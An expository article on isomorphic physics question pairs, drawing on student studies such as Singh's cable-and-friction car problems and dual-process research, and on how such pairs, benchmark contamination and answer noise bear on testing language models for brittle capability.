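# Isomorphic physics questions as a test for brittle capability in language models

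## What isomorphic questions are and what an inconsistent answer can mean

Isomorphic questions differ in wording, setting or numbers, but an expert solves them with the same principle. Physics education researchers give students pairs of these questions, and many students answer only one of the two correctly. Similarly, people who test language models now take a question that a model answers correctly, change the names, numbers or phrasing, and check whether the model still answers correctly.

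In *Model Analysis*, Bao and Redish describe a pair of questions that Steinberg and Sabella gave to engineering students at the University of Maryland. In one, a metal sphere rests on a platform that descends at constant velocity. In the other, a cable lifts an elevator at constant velocity. By Newton's first law, an object moving at constant velocity has no net force on it, so in both cases the upward force equals the weight. 90% of the students got the sphere question right, but only 54% got the elevator question right, with 36% answering that the cable pulls harder than gravity. Sabella later found that the difference in direction, down for the sphere and up for the elevator, mattered little.

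The platform, the cable and the laboratory vocabulary are surface features, which are details that can change without changing the principle needed to answer the question. Many of these students may have known the first law but not seen that it applied to elevators. Whether this explanation is right for a student or a machine depends partly on what makes two questions the same.

### When two questions count as the same

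In mathematics, an isomorphism is a one-to-one matching that preserves structure. Greer and Harel (1998), in *The Role of Isomorphisms in Mathematical Cognition*, describe a fourth-grader, Brandon, who built every possible tower of four cubes in two colours and some weeks later listed every pizza that could be made with four optional toppings. He slowly worked out, using a chart, that the 16 towers match the 16 pizzas. Each position in the tower stands for a topping, and the colour of the cube there shows whether that topping is on the pizza.

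The psychologists Herbert Simon and John Hayes applied the idea to puzzles in the 1970s. The exact definition, given in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988), treats a puzzle as a set of states (the possible arrangements) and operators (the permitted moves). Two puzzles are isomorphic if their states and operators match one to one, so that whenever a move connects two states in one puzzle, the matching move connects the matching states in the other. The standard example is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves three disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In an isomorphic version, three monsters pass globes around until each holds the globe of its own size. Anyone can check the match mechanically by writing out the states and moves of both puzzles.

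Two puzzles can be the same in this strict sense and still differ in difficulty. VanLehn reports an experiment in which some versions of the Tower of Hanoi took people 16 times as long as others, 29.39 minutes against 1.83. But replacing the missionaries and cannibals in a well-known river-crossing puzzle with elves and men did not measurably change the solution times or the pattern of moves. VanLehn could not explain why only some changes affected difficulty.

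Wu and Ismaili (2026), in *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models*, point out that physics problems can rarely be matched step by step, because people solve the same problem in different ways. The field therefore uses a looser definition. Singh (2016), in *Assessing Student Expertise in Introductory Physics with Isomorphic Problems, Part I*, calls two problems isomorphic if they require the same physics principle. This definition covers a wide range of pairs. Two projectile problems may differ only in launch speed, or one may concern a kicked football and the other a stone thrown from a cliff. One problem may ask for a calculation and the other for an explanation. In the least similar pairs, one problem contains a misleading feature, as when a cable holds a car in one question and friction holds it in the other.

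Under the looser definition, whether two questions count as isomorphic is a matter of judgement. Wu and Ismaili say that no definition is commonly accepted. Researchers disagree even under the strict definition. Singh cites the Tower of Hanoi and the missionaries and cannibals as an isomorphic pair, while VanLehn treats them as separate families, each with its own isomorphs.

Calling two problems isomorphic also reflects an expert's judgement. A physicist sees a skater pulling in her arms and a neutron star collapsing under its own gravity as the same problem, since no external torque acts on either and angular momentum stays constant. Beginners tend to sort problems by the objects in them, such as inclined planes or pulleys. *Using Isomorphic Problems to Learn Introductory Physics* (2016) describes the converse error, in which students were more likely than faculty to rate two problems as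 similar when the problems looked alike but needed different principles.

Experts find numbers the easiest surface feature to dismiss, but pupils do not always dismiss them. Greer and Harel recount interviews in which 12- and 13-year-olds chose an operation for finding the price of a cheese. Many correctly chose multiplication for 5 kg at 28 kronor a kilo, but switched to division for 0.923 kg at 27.50 kronor a kilo, probably because they saw that the answer had to be smaller than 27.50 and believed that multiplication makes numbers bigger. These pupils saw a different kind of problem where a mathematician would see only different numbers, and they kept to their view even when probed. Only testing can show whether a language model's errors follow the expert's grouping of questions, the pupils' or some other one.

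### Two accounts of why students are inconsistent

On one account, students arrive with misconceptions, which are mistaken theories that are stable and apply across many settings. In *What students' learning of representations tells us about constructivism*, Elby gives the example of the belief that motion requires force, which McCloskey compared to the impetus theory of medieval philosophers. A student with this belief will say that there is a net forward force on a desk moving across the floor at constant velocity. The same student may also say that a ball thrown in outer space drifts forever, which contradicts the belief. Defenders of the account reply that a student can hold two competing conceptions, or may be midway between the old idea and the new. Elby objects that these replies allow for inconsistency but don't predict which questions will reveal it.

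On the rival account, which Andrea diSessa named "knowledge in pieces", students have no such theory. They have many small generalisations from experience, and each setting activates only some of them. Elby explains the desk and the ball with two of these generalisations. One is that a continuing effect needs a continuing cause, as a light bulb needs a supply of energy. The other is that an effect can outlast its cause, as a bell keeps ringing after a hammer strikes it. The desk tends to activate the first idea and the ball the second. Each idea works in some situations and fails in others. In *Misconceptions Reconceived*, Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1993) therefore questioned the view that students' ideas are strongly held flaws, and argued that expertise grows out of those ideas.

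*A Friendly Introduction to “Knowledge in Pieces”* (diSessa, 2018) recounts an interview that shows how much the setting can matter. A student, J, correctly explained that only gravity acts on a tossed ball after it leaves the hand. The interviewer then asked what happens at the peak. Over a few minutes, J built a different explanation, in which an upward force from the hand opposes gravity, balances it at the peak and is then overcome by it. J kept moving between the two explanations in later sessions, despite direct criticism and computer-based teaching. Another student, K, began with the two-force explanation, abandoned it under similar questioning and never went back to it. A test that recorded only first answers would have classed J as competent and K as holding the misconception.

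Test scores alone often can't distinguish between two explanations for inconsistent answers to isomorphic questions. *Assessing Student Expertise in Introductory Physics with Isomorphic Problems, Part II* (Singh, 2016) offers both for students who missed the connection between problems with and without friction. The students may have had a misconception too robust for the paired problem to help, or the context may have automatically triggered a fragment of knowledge.

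### Prompts, benchmarks and contamination

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, picks one, and repeats. The prompt may contain just a question, or also instructions and worked examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and the score is usually the share that are right. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) gives MMLU and HumanEval as examples. MMLU has thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. HumanEval has short programming problems, and a computer checks the model's code by running tests on it.

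A model can answer the same prompt differently across runs because it normally chooses each token at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the model should always choose the most probable token at temperature zero, while chance plays a part above zero. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right option and 0.4 to a wrong one. If it samples with those probabilities, it will be wrong in four runs out of ten. At temperature zero, it will be right every time, but if a trivial rewording lowers the right option's probability to 0.49, it will be wrong every time.

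Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same question. *GYROval* (2026) reports a test from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in which 1,000 identical runs of a large open-weight model at temperature zero yielded 80 different completions. The completions differed because the way the server groups requests into batches slightly alters the arithmetic. With software that removed this dependence, all 1,000 were the same. According to *M-GATE* (2026), accuracy can vary by a few points between runs, especially in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps in which an early difference can grow. The answer is at risk of changing when two options are almost equally probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across runs and found that the variation is negligible near 0 or 1 and significant between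 0.2 and 0.8.

Contamination is the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data. Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the web, where benchmarks circulate. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* also counts paraphrases, translations and derivative discussions as contamination, so deleting exact copies from the training data does not remove it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that new benchmarks soon appear in other repositories and on discussion forums, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) considers contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. Like a student who saw the exam beforehand, a contaminated model may give the right answer to a published question without being able to work it out.

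A capability is brittle if a model succeeds on a task but fails when the task's surface features change and the task itself does not. An obvious way to check for this is to reword the benchmark by writing variants of its items. A variant is a changed version of a test item that is meant to keep the same solution method, though the answer may change.

### What can split a pair

Call the plain or original question the first, and the reworded one the second. The pair can come out in four ways.

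| | Second question right | Second question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First question right** | Both right | Only the first right |
| **First question wrong** | Only the second right | Both wrong |

A pair is split if it lands in one of the two mixed cells. At least four things can put it there.

The test-taker may lack the knowledge and have got one question right by luck or from memory. Dufresne, Leonard and Gerace (2002) compared students' answers to a question from the Force Concept Inventory, a widely used multiple-choice test on force and motion, with their answers to two related questions. A correct answer to the Inventory question was, more often than not, a false sign of deep understanding. A model can also answer correctly without the knowledge if its training data contained the question, and this contamination produces correct answers more reliably than luck does.

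An inconsistent answer can also mean that the test-taker has shown the relevant knowledge elsewhere but does not apply it to this question. This diagnosis, recognition failure, interests physics teachers most because such a student may need a reminder more than another lecture. It requires separate evidence that the student has the knowledge, which some researchers get by asking a question without a misleading cue before asking one with the cue. On the knowledge-in-pieces account, it is disputable whether "having" a principle means anything definite apart from the settings in which a person uses it.

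Sometimes a test-taker's answers are inconsistent because the question pair is flawed. Wu and Ismaili had a language-model system write 247 new multiple-choice questions from 13 originals. They judged that 89% were solvable as written but only 59% preserved the logic of the wrong options, which matters because physics teachers base wrong options on common mistakes. One variant asked for the distance to a point 4 megameters along one axis and 7 along the other. The distance is √65, or about 8.06 megameters. The options were 11, 8, 7 and "none of the above". The system marked "none of the above" as correct, but Wu and Ismaili thought the answer should be 8. A test-taker who answered the original correctly and chose 8 on the variant would have been marked wrong on the variant, producing a split pair.

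That leaves answer noise, meaning changes in correctness that have no systematic cause and also occur when someone repeats the same question or alters it in a way that should not matter. Lasry, Rosenfield and colleagues (2011), in *The puzzling reliability of the Force Concept Inventory*, gave the 30-question test to 100 students twice within a week, with no teaching of mechanics in between. The average score barely changed, from 46.9% to 48.5%, but 31% of the individual answers did: 8% from right to wrong, 10% from wrong to right, and 13% from one wrong option to another. So 18% of the time, a student got a question right on one attempt and wrong on the other. Davenport (2008), in *The Reliability of the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation*, found a similar pattern with another test given four weeks apart. Group results were stable, but introductory students gave the same answer to only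 about 60% of the questions.

Chance alone can make many pairs inconsistent. Suppose a test-taker answers each question correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It gets both questions in a pair right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the other 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs, it gets one question right and the other wrong, even though wording has no effect. If an evaluator looked only at pairs whose first answer was right, the second answer would be wrong in 20% of them.

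For a general probability *p*, the split rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 50% when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 9.5% when *p* is 0.95. Someone who guesses blindly among five options has *p* = 0.2 and splits 32% of pairs, the same rate as the fairly competent test-taker with *p* = 0.8. Distinguishing them requires the share of pairs with both answers right, which is 4% for the guesser and 64% for the competent test-taker.

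The 32% figure is a rough upper limit because it assumes the same uncertainty on every question. A test-taker who is sure of four fifths of the material and always fails on the rest also scores 80%, but splits no pairs if the two questions in each pair are either both in the known material or both outside it. Real test-takers lie in between. In the study by Lasry and colleagues, a single common probability would have predicted that about half of the repeated questions would split, but only 18% did. An evaluator therefore has to measure the noise by asking again, rather than infer it from the average score. At temperature zero, a model for which two answers are almost equally probable may give the same one each time the identical prompt is repeated, then switch after an irrelevant change of wording, so the measurement should also include harmless rewordings.

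The direction of the splits is more informative than their number. If two questions are equally hard, noise produces as many splits in one direction as in the other. If the same students answered both questions in the Maryland pair, those who were right only on the sphere must outnumber those who were right only on the elevator by 90 − 54 = 36 percentage points, however noisy the individual answers were. But the counts alone do not show whether the test-taker had memorised the first question, the second contained a misleading cue, or the second was simply harder, because any of these could produce a lopsided table.

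Physics education researchers have spent years finding ways to tell these cases apart in students and to help students who have the knowledge but don't use it. The question is whether the same diagnosis and remedies work for a language model that answers one version of a question correctly and fails another, and how often the failure is instead due to contamination, a faulty variant or noise.

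## A car held by a cable and a car held by friction

Chandralekha Singh, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, gave students pairs of mechanics questions to find out whether solving one would help them solve the other, which needs the same principle. In one pair, a car weighing 15,000 N is at rest on a 30° slope. In the cable question, a cable parallel to the frictionless slope holds the car, and students have to find the tension in the cable. In the friction question, friction between the tyres and the road holds the car, and students have to find the frictional force. Both answers are 7,500 N. In *Effect of Misconception on Transfer in Problem Solving* (2016, first published in 2007), Singh reports that 61% of the students who took both questions got the cable question right and only 17% got the friction question right.

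### Why both answers are 7,500 N

Three forces act on the car in each question. Gravity pulls it straight down with a force of 15,000 N. The road exerts a normal force, at right angles to its surface. The third force, from the cable or from friction, acts along the slope. The car stays at rest, so the forces along the slope must cancel. Gravity pulls the car downhill with 15,000 × sin 30° = 7,500 N, so the third force must be 7,500 N uphill, whether the cable or friction supplies it.

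The friction question also includes two numbers that the solver does not need: a coefficient of static friction of 0.90 and a coefficient of kinetic friction of 0.80. These relate friction to the normal force *N*, which here is 15,000 × cos 30°, or about 13,000 N. Kinetic friction acts between sliding surfaces and equals the kinetic coefficient times *N*. Static friction acts between surfaces that are not sliding, and it takes whatever value keeps them from sliding, up to a limit:

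*f*ₛ ≤ *μ*ₛ*N* = 0.90 × 13,000 N ≈ 11,700 N

The limit shows only that the tyres can hold the car, because gravity's downhill pull of 7,500 N is below it. Students who read the inequality as an equation answer 11,700 N. An uphill force of that size would exceed gravity's pull by 4,200 N, so the parked car would accelerate up the slope.

Both questions had the same five options: 7,500, 10,400, 11,700, 13,000 and 15,000 N. Each wrong option is a quantity that a student can compute from the friction question, so a wrong choice suggests which calculation the student did. The 10,400 N option is the normal force multiplied by the coefficient of kinetic friction, 13,000 N is the normal force, and 15,000 N is the weight.

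### Wrong answers that cluster

The students were taking calculus-based introductory courses, and the questions counted towards their grades. One group of 272 answered the cable question and then the friction question, without being told that the two matched. A separate group of 115 answered only the friction question, and 16% got it right. The group that had answered the cable question first did about as well on the friction question. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups is about −7 to +9 percentage points, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

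Noise in students' answers cannot explain the gap between the two questions, because the share of students who answered only the cable question correctly must have been 44 percentage points higher than the share who answered only the friction question correctly.

The wrong answers are more informative than the score. Singh found that 17% of students answered correctly, close to the 20% expected from blind guessing among five options, so the score alone would not have ruled out guessing. But about 40% of students chose 11,700 N and about 20% chose 10,400 N. If the students who missed the question had been guessing, about 21% of the class would have chosen each of the four wrong options. Anyone who records only whether each answer is right, for a class or for a language model, loses the evidence that many of the wrong answers came from one calculation.

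A student can also reach the correct number with a wrong idea. Lin and Singh (2016), in *Challenges in Analogical Reasoning*, reproduce written work from students who had the solved cable problem beside them while working on the friction problem. One wrote down both the correct equation and the mistaken one, *f* = *μ*ₛ*N*, and reached 7,500 N. The mistake showed only in the normal force, which the student calculated as 7,500 ÷ 0.90 = 8,333 N instead of 13,000 N. This student would have got full marks on a multiple-choice test. Another student found 7,500 N, then multiplied it by each coefficient and added the results to get 12,750 N.

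Singh next tried to make the similarity harder to miss. Forty-five students first had to pick the correct force diagram, a drawing that shows every force on the car as an arrow, for each situation. For the cable, 89% picked the right diagram, and for friction, 69% did. About a quarter wrongly had friction pointing down the slope. On the numerical questions, 69% got the cable right and 14% got friction right. So at least 55% of the students picked a correct diagram for friction and then gave a magnitude for the force that contradicts the diagram, given that the car is at rest.

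Singh repeated this version with 479 students in a larger study, first published in 2008. Of these, 72% answered the cable question correctly and 28% the friction question, compared with 20% of 81 students who saw the friction question alone. A gap of 8 points would arise by chance about one time in seven, and Singh reports no significant improvement. But with only 81 students in the comparison group, the data are also compatible with a real gain of up to about 18 points, so the diagrams may have helped a minority of students.

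### Friction in other settings

The same thing happened with a table on a rug. In the easier question, you pull on a box on a frictionless surface, and a stronger person called Arnold keeps it still by pulling the other way, so his force must equal yours. In the friction question, you push a 1,000 N table with 400 N and it does not move, so friction must also be 400 N. Of the 272 students who answered both questions, 69% were right about Arnold and 24% were right about the table. Of the 115 who saw only the table question, 22% got it right. About 40% chose 600 N, which is the coefficient of static friction, 0.60, times the table's weight.

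A question about a packing crate shows what students do when they have no coefficient of friction to multiply by. The crate is at rest while one force of 600 N pushes it left and another of 200 N pushes it right, so friction must be supplying 400 N to the right. When the 600 N force is removed, friction needs to supply only 200 N to the left, less than it supplied before, so the crate stays at rest and the resultant force is zero. Only 15% of 131 students answered correctly. Almost half said it was impossible to tell from the information given.

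In another pair of questions, friction is irrelevant to the answer. The first asks how much work you do on a box of books when you push it 1.5 m along a ramp at constant speed with a steady force of 500 N. The answer is 500 N × 1.5 m = 750 J. The second question keeps the same force and distance but adds that a frictional force of 300 N opposes you. The answer is still 750 J, because the work you do depends only on your force and the distance. Of 131 students, 65% answered the first question correctly and 27% answered the second correctly. Many of those interviewed confused the work done by the person with the total work done on the box, and said friction must make the job harder.

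That intuition is sound in ordinary life. If pushing a box up a frictionless ramp at constant speed takes 500 N, adding 300 N of friction to the same ramp raises the push needed to 800 N. For the push to stay at 500 N, the second ramp must be gentler or the second box lighter, and neither detail is in the question. Some students who missed it may have been thinking about a more realistic comparison than the one in the question. In the 2008 study the gap was about as large, with 71% and 32% answering correctly. Of the students who saw only the friction version, 30% answered correctly.

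### Pairs in which the first question helped

Students could use one question to answer another when friction was not involved. One pair from the 2008 study used the spinning skater and the collapsing star, which both spin faster because their angular momentum stays constant. Among students who saw the star question alone, 23% got it right, compared with 52% of those who also had the skater question. One student said in an interview that the star's angular momentum could not change because it was like the skater's. That left two options, and the student picked the one in which the star spins faster.

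The table shows how often students answered the second question of a pair correctly, alone and with its partner.

| First question | Second question | Second question alone | With the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning skater | Collapsing star | 23% of 65 | 52% of 289 |
| Calculation in which mass cancels | Conceptual question on the same principle | 55% of 215 | 80% of 289 |
| Batman drops into a moving boat | Rain falls into a moving cart | 53% of 150 | 71% of 289 |
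| Change in momentum, in symbols | Momenta of two ships | 39% of 138 | 58% of 289 |
| Bandit drops into a moving cart | Putty lands on a turntable | 64% of 65 | 86% of 289 |
| Time for a projectile to reach its peak | Flight times of three projectiles | 44% of 150 | 51% of 289 |
| Car and cable | Car and friction | 20% of 81 | 28% of 479 |
| Arnold and the box | Table on a rug | 24% of 190 | 30% of 150 |
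| Frictionless ramp | Ramp with friction | 30% of 81 | 32% of 150 |

The published statistics for the ships are wrong. The row lists a p-value of 0.40, which would mean that chance could easily produce the gap, but its chi-square of 36.0 implies a p-value of about two in a billion. The counts, about 54 of 138 students against 168 of 289, give a chi-square of about 13.5 and a p-value of about 0.0002. The improvement is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, though the evidence is weaker than the printed chi-square implies. The 0.40 also appears in the row above, so it may be a copying error.

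Some students benefited from the first question without solving it. Only 49% got the Batman calculation right, but 71% of the same students got the rain question right, so at least 22% got it right after missing the Batman one. Some made an algebra slip or wrongly included Batman's vertical speed, but still understood that the boat slows down when he lands in it. With the ships, some students chose a wrong formula that happened not to contain the mass and correctly concluded that the ships' masses did not matter, so part of the rise in the paired score came from wrong reasoning.

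In all five pairs that began with a calculation, students did about as well on the calculation whether or not a conceptual question followed. They could go back and change their answers, but Singh suspects that few did in the time available.

Students who saw only the conceptual question could have turned it into a calculation by choosing symbols for the quantities and working through the equations, but they almost never did. In interviews, most were reluctant even when the interviewer suggested it, and preferred to go with their gut feeling. Singh suggests that converting the question may have overloaded them. Many probably had the mathematics they needed, since students did reasonably well on several of the calculations, but they did not treat it as a way to answer a question without numbers.

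Other question pairs had obstacles besides friction. For the projectiles, students had to see that the whole flight takes twice as long as the climb to the peak, and that the horizontal distance is irrelevant. In a pair about rolling objects that needed conservation of energy, only 38% solved the first question, so most students had little to carry over. The success rate on the second question rose only from 23% to 30%.

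A pair in which both questions are hard shows this more clearly. Singh asked students about a spinning wheel dropped onto the floor and a pool ball struck by a cue. Both slip at first and then roll, and students had to say how the coefficient of friction affects the speed at which rolling begins. It has no effect, because doubling the coefficient doubles the rate at which the speed changes but halves the time spent slipping. Of the 67 students who saw only the wheel, 43% said that more friction would lower the rolling speed, compared with 76% of the 70 who saw only the ball. Another 49 students answered both questions, and the pattern was the same. Of the roughly seven students who correctly said that friction made no difference to the wheel, all but one gave faulty reasons.

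Singh also gave the wheel question to 20 physics professors with little time to think, and 17 focused almost entirely on either the force or the slipping time. When even experts do not immediately see the principle that two questions share, failing to connect the questions is poor evidence that someone thinks like a beginner.

### How Singh explains the friction result

On the misconceptions account, the students believed that static friction is always at its maximum, and they believed it so strongly that solving the cable question did not change their minds. Singh suggests that students may have generalised from practice problems, which often set static friction to its maximum. If so, teachers would have to change the belief before paired questions could help, for example by having students predict what will happen in a concrete situation and then showing them what actually happens.

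The knowledge-in-pieces account does not assume that the student holds a stable belief. On this account, the word "friction" and the two coefficients automatically bring a formula to mind. The formula gives an answer that makes sense to the student, who then has no reason to reconsider the cable. Singh compares this to Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people settle for the first option that seems good enough.

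The interviews fit either account. Students often said that the friction problem had to be solved differently because friction has a special formula. When the interviewer pointed out that the car was at rest in both questions, with the same weight and normal force, only some seemed concerned. Others replied that a force diagram is for tension, which has no formula, and that one should use the formula for friction.

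The wrong answers give some support to the second account. About 20% of students, and 30% of those who also chose diagrams, multiplied by the *kinetic* coefficient although the car was not sliding. A belief that static friction is always at its maximum does not explain this error, or the one about the work done on the ramp, where the frictional force was given but not needed. Both errors rest on the assumption that if a question mentions friction, friction must enter the calculation. But a defender of the misconceptions account can say that students hold several mistaken beliefs about friction, and Singh does list several.

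A third explanation, from Lin and Singh, is that many students see physics as a collection of unrelated formulas and do not expect two problems to agree, so a contradiction between them does not bother them. *A Framework for Understanding the Patterns of Student Reasoning Difficulties* (2015) similarly treats the car pair as a case of students overlooking mathematical consistency, especially when they have a strong competing idea. If so, correcting the friction formula would fix the friction question, but students would be just as likely to accept the next contradiction.

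It is also unclear whether the students lacked knowledge or failed to recognise that it applied. Someone who solves the cable question can balance forces on a slope, which is enough to solve the friction question. But to trust the balance of forces over the formula, a student may also need to know that the formula gives only an upper limit, which the cable question does not test. Some students who missed the friction question may have known about the limit and not thought of it, while others may never have understood it, and both groups would choose 11,700 N.

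### Limits of the comparison

Singh always gave the paired questions back to back and in the same order, and allowed an average of 2.5 minutes for each. The back-to-back placement should have made the similarity easier to notice, which makes the friction result more striking. The time limit makes it less striking, since a student in a hurry is more likely to rely on a formula. Because the friction question never came first, the results do not show whether working on it first would have hurt performance on the cable question. Singh suggested studying the order and spacing of the questions in future research.

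The students who saw both questions may also have been stronger to begin with, since instructors decided which questions their classes would take and Singh does not report assigning students at random to one question or two. On the momentum calculation, the 289 students who saw both questions did no better than the 138 who saw only the calculation (54% against 59%), which is evidence against this. But the students who saw only the ships question were a separate group and may have been weaker. The star result is especially uncertain. Its comparison group had only 65 students, and groups of the same size, which may have been the same class, were also the baseline for two other questions with large gains. If that class was weak, the rise from 23% to 52% overstates how much the skater question helped.

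Students in one course also answered a survey about the pairs. More than half said the pairing was obvious, and about 40% said one question in a pair had helped them with the other. These are self-reports that cover many pairs together, but they suggest that noticing a pair is easier than using it.

Genaro Zavala and Pablo Barniol studied the effect of order in *A Detailed Analysis of Isomorphic Problems* (2013). They gave vector problems to 330 students finishing a mechanics course and tracked how answers changed from one problem to its partner. In one pair, students had to multiply a vector by a negative number, which reverses its direction. One version was plain mathematics, and the other made the vector a velocity. They report that doing the velocity problem first significantly affected performance on the plain one. A researcher who used only one order would have missed this effect or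 mistaken it for a difference in difficulty.

Their other pair of problems was about the dot product, which multiplies one vector's length by the part of another that lies along it. Physicists use it to calculate work from force and displacement. A large proportion of students answered the problem about work correctly but then missed the same problem without a physical setting. The physical setting seems to have helped here, whereas mentioning friction on the ramp hurt, so adding a setting to a question can raise or lower scores.

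### Changing the story and keeping the cue

Random assignment avoids the problem of unequal groups. Garcia and Kryjevskaia (2025), in *Determining how context matters in an algebra-based physics class*, used it to test whether familiar settings would help life-science students. They worked with biology education researchers to rewrite four sets of physics questions, and reported one set in detail. In the original, a magnet weighing 1 N sticks to the side of a refrigerator while a hand pushes up on it with 0.5 N. The magnet does not move, so friction must supply the other 0.5 N upwards. In the new version, a gecko clings to a wall while someone pushes up on it.

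The new setting made no measurable difference. Of the 72 students who got the magnet, 39% correctly said that friction points up, as did 37% of the 76 who got the gecko. Another 44% said "down" for the magnet and 46% for the gecko, usually reasoning that friction must oppose the push. Garcia and Kryjevskaia think that the visible hand, which appears in both versions, prompts this answer and that many students accept it without checking whether the forces balance.

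The gecko question also explained how the tiny hairs on a gecko's feet grip the wall, so it was not an exact copy. The course had not used biological examples, and students answered online for credit that depended on effort. With about 75 students in each group, the study could also have missed a difference of up to about 15 points. Still, the results for the other three sets were largely the same. Together with Singh's pairs, they suggest a new story matters less than whether the question contains a cue to a wrong line of reasoning.

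However, each student saw only one version, so the averages could be equal even if some students would have answered the magnet version correctly and the gecko version wrongly, as long as a similar number would have done the reverse. The averages also don't show how many of the students who answered "down" knew how to balance the forces. Garcia and Kryjevskaia note that in earlier research, many who made this error had applied Newton's second law correctly to similar problems. To find out whether a particular student can do so, a researcher has to ask that student a second question that needs the same knowledge but doesn't include the misleading hand.

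## A screening question followed by a misleading one

The refrigerator magnet question already had a screening question. Kryjevskaia, Stetzer and colleagues (2020), in *Designing research-based instructional materials that leverage dual-process theories of reasoning*, first asked students about a block at rest on a table. The block weighs 50 N, the table pushes up on it with 30 N, and students have to say whether a thin rod glued to the block exerts an upward force, a downward force or none. Because the block is at rest, the forces on it must cancel, so the rod must be pulling up with 20 N. They then asked the magnet question, with a weight of 10 N and an upward push of 6 N. Most students answered the block question correctly, but only about a third of those students also answered the magnet question correctly.

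The block question is a screening question. It has no misleading cue, and it checks whether a student can balance the forces on an object at rest. The magnet question is the target question. It needs the same knowledge, but it mentions a hand, which is a cue to a wrong answer. A student who fails the screening question probably lacks the knowledge. If a student passes it and then fails the target, recognition failure is more likely, because the student used the same knowledge minutes earlier.

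This inference depends on how well the two questions match. The magnet question also involves a magnetic force, which introductory courses usually don't cover until the second semester, so students may simply have found it confusing. Kryjevskaia and colleagues checked the students' written explanations for signs of this confusion. Most students who answered wrongly wrote that friction must oppose the hand, and typically did not mention magnetism.

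### A fast first idea and a check that may not happen

Kryjevskaia and colleagues explain the failures with dual-process theories from cognitive psychology, which divide thinking into two processes. Process 1 is fast and automatic, and supplies a first idea. Process 2 is slow and deliberate, and may or may not check that idea. The standard illustration is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Most people can work this out once they learn that 10 cents is wrong, so they already knew the arithmetic they needed.

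Kryjevskaia, Heron and Heckler (2021), in *Intuitive or rational?*, apply the theory to a pair of friction questions. The screening question shows a box that stays at rest on a rough floor while a horizontal force of 30 N pulls it, so friction must also be 30 N. The target question shows two identical boxes, each at rest under a 30 N pull, on surfaces with coefficients of static friction of 0.4 and 0.6. Friction is again 30 N on both boxes, but many students say it is greater on the rougher surface.

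The coefficients matter in another question from *Exploring how interventions aligned with dual process theories support student reasoning* (2024), which has the same boxes and surfaces but is about the force needed to start each box moving. Each box has a mass of 10 kg, so friction can reach about 39 N on the smoother surface and 59 N on the rougher one before the box slips. The box on the rougher surface therefore needs the larger force. A student who thinks of roughness first will get this question right and the target question wrong.

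Kryjevskaia and colleagues identify four points at which reasoning can fail, which they call hazards:

- Hazard A is a wrong first idea. The coefficients draw attention away from the fact that neither box moves, and the student takes the question to be about roughness.
- Hazard B is accepting the first idea with little or no checking. A student who writes only that friction is greater because the coefficient is greater has probably done this.
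- Hazard C is a biased or ineffective check. The student looks for support and finds it in the formula *f* = *μN*, which gives only the maximum friction. One student remarked that people would probably think friction was the same because neither box moves, but then trusted the formula instead.
- Hazard D is knowledge too weak to expose the mistake. One student tried to recall the relevant equations and forces, was unsure of the result, and "went with my intuitive reasoning".

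A wrong first idea does no lasting harm if process 2 replaces it, though this can be uncomfortable. A student called Adam answered the box question correctly and explained that the coefficient matters only for the maximum friction, but still worried about having "thought myself into a wrong answer". Experts often avoid this struggle because years of practice have trained them to notice through process 1 that the boxes are at rest.

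Hazard D is a case of missing knowledge, while hazards B and C look more like recognition failure. But *Helping Students Recognize and Resolve Reasoning Inconsistencies* (Kellar, 2025) also lists inadequate knowledge as a possible cause of hazards A and B. Neither the one-box question nor Singh's cable question tests whether a student knows that *μN* is only an upper limit.

The published figures for the two boxes also contain an error. *Exploring and supporting student reasoning in physics by leveraging dual-process theories* (Speirs, Stetzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 83% of students in an earlier study passed the screening question. On the target question, it reports that about 65% were right and about 45% gave the common wrong answer, which adds up to 110%.

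The 45% is probably a slip, because 35% would fit both the 65% and another figure in the same summary. Speirs and colleagues say that more than 20% of the students who passed the screening question then used the common wrong reasoning on the target. Only 17% of students failed the screening question, so if 45% of all students gave the common wrong answer, at least 28% of all students must have given it after passing. That is a third of those who passed. If 35% gave it, the minimum is 18% of all students, or 22% of those who passed.

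### Features that attract attention

Speirs and colleagues define a salient distracting feature as one that immediately draws attention away from the rest of the task, is easy to process and cues a wrong line of reasoning. Their main example comes from Andrew Heckler, a physicist at Ohio State University, who showed students graphs of two cars' positions over time and asked when the cars had the same speed. In one graph the lines were parallel, so their slopes, which represent the cars' speeds, were always equal, and 90% of students said so. In the other graph the lines had the same slope at time A and crossed at time B. On this question, 60% of students correctly chose A and 40% chose B, the time at which the cars had the same position but different speeds.

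The same students answered both questions, so at least 30% must have been right about the parallel lines and wrong about the crossing ones. A student who firmly believed that a line's height shows the speed should have said that the cars on parallel lines never had the same speed, and hardly anyone did. This pair also isolates the cue better than the magnet and block questions do, because only the lines differ. But a student could correctly answer "the same" for the parallel lines just because they look alike, without thinking about slope.

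Speirs and Sandlin (2025), in *Using Eye-tracking to Study Intuitive Reasoning on a Kinematics Graph Tasks*, asked 63 students two screening questions about speed on a graph before showing them the crossing lines. Of the 25 who passed both, 11 chose the crossing point. None of the 27 who failed the screening questions answered the target question correctly. Eye tracking showed that 56 of the 63 students looked at the crossing point first, including all 15 who went on to answer correctly. The difference between right and wrong answers must therefore arise after that first look.

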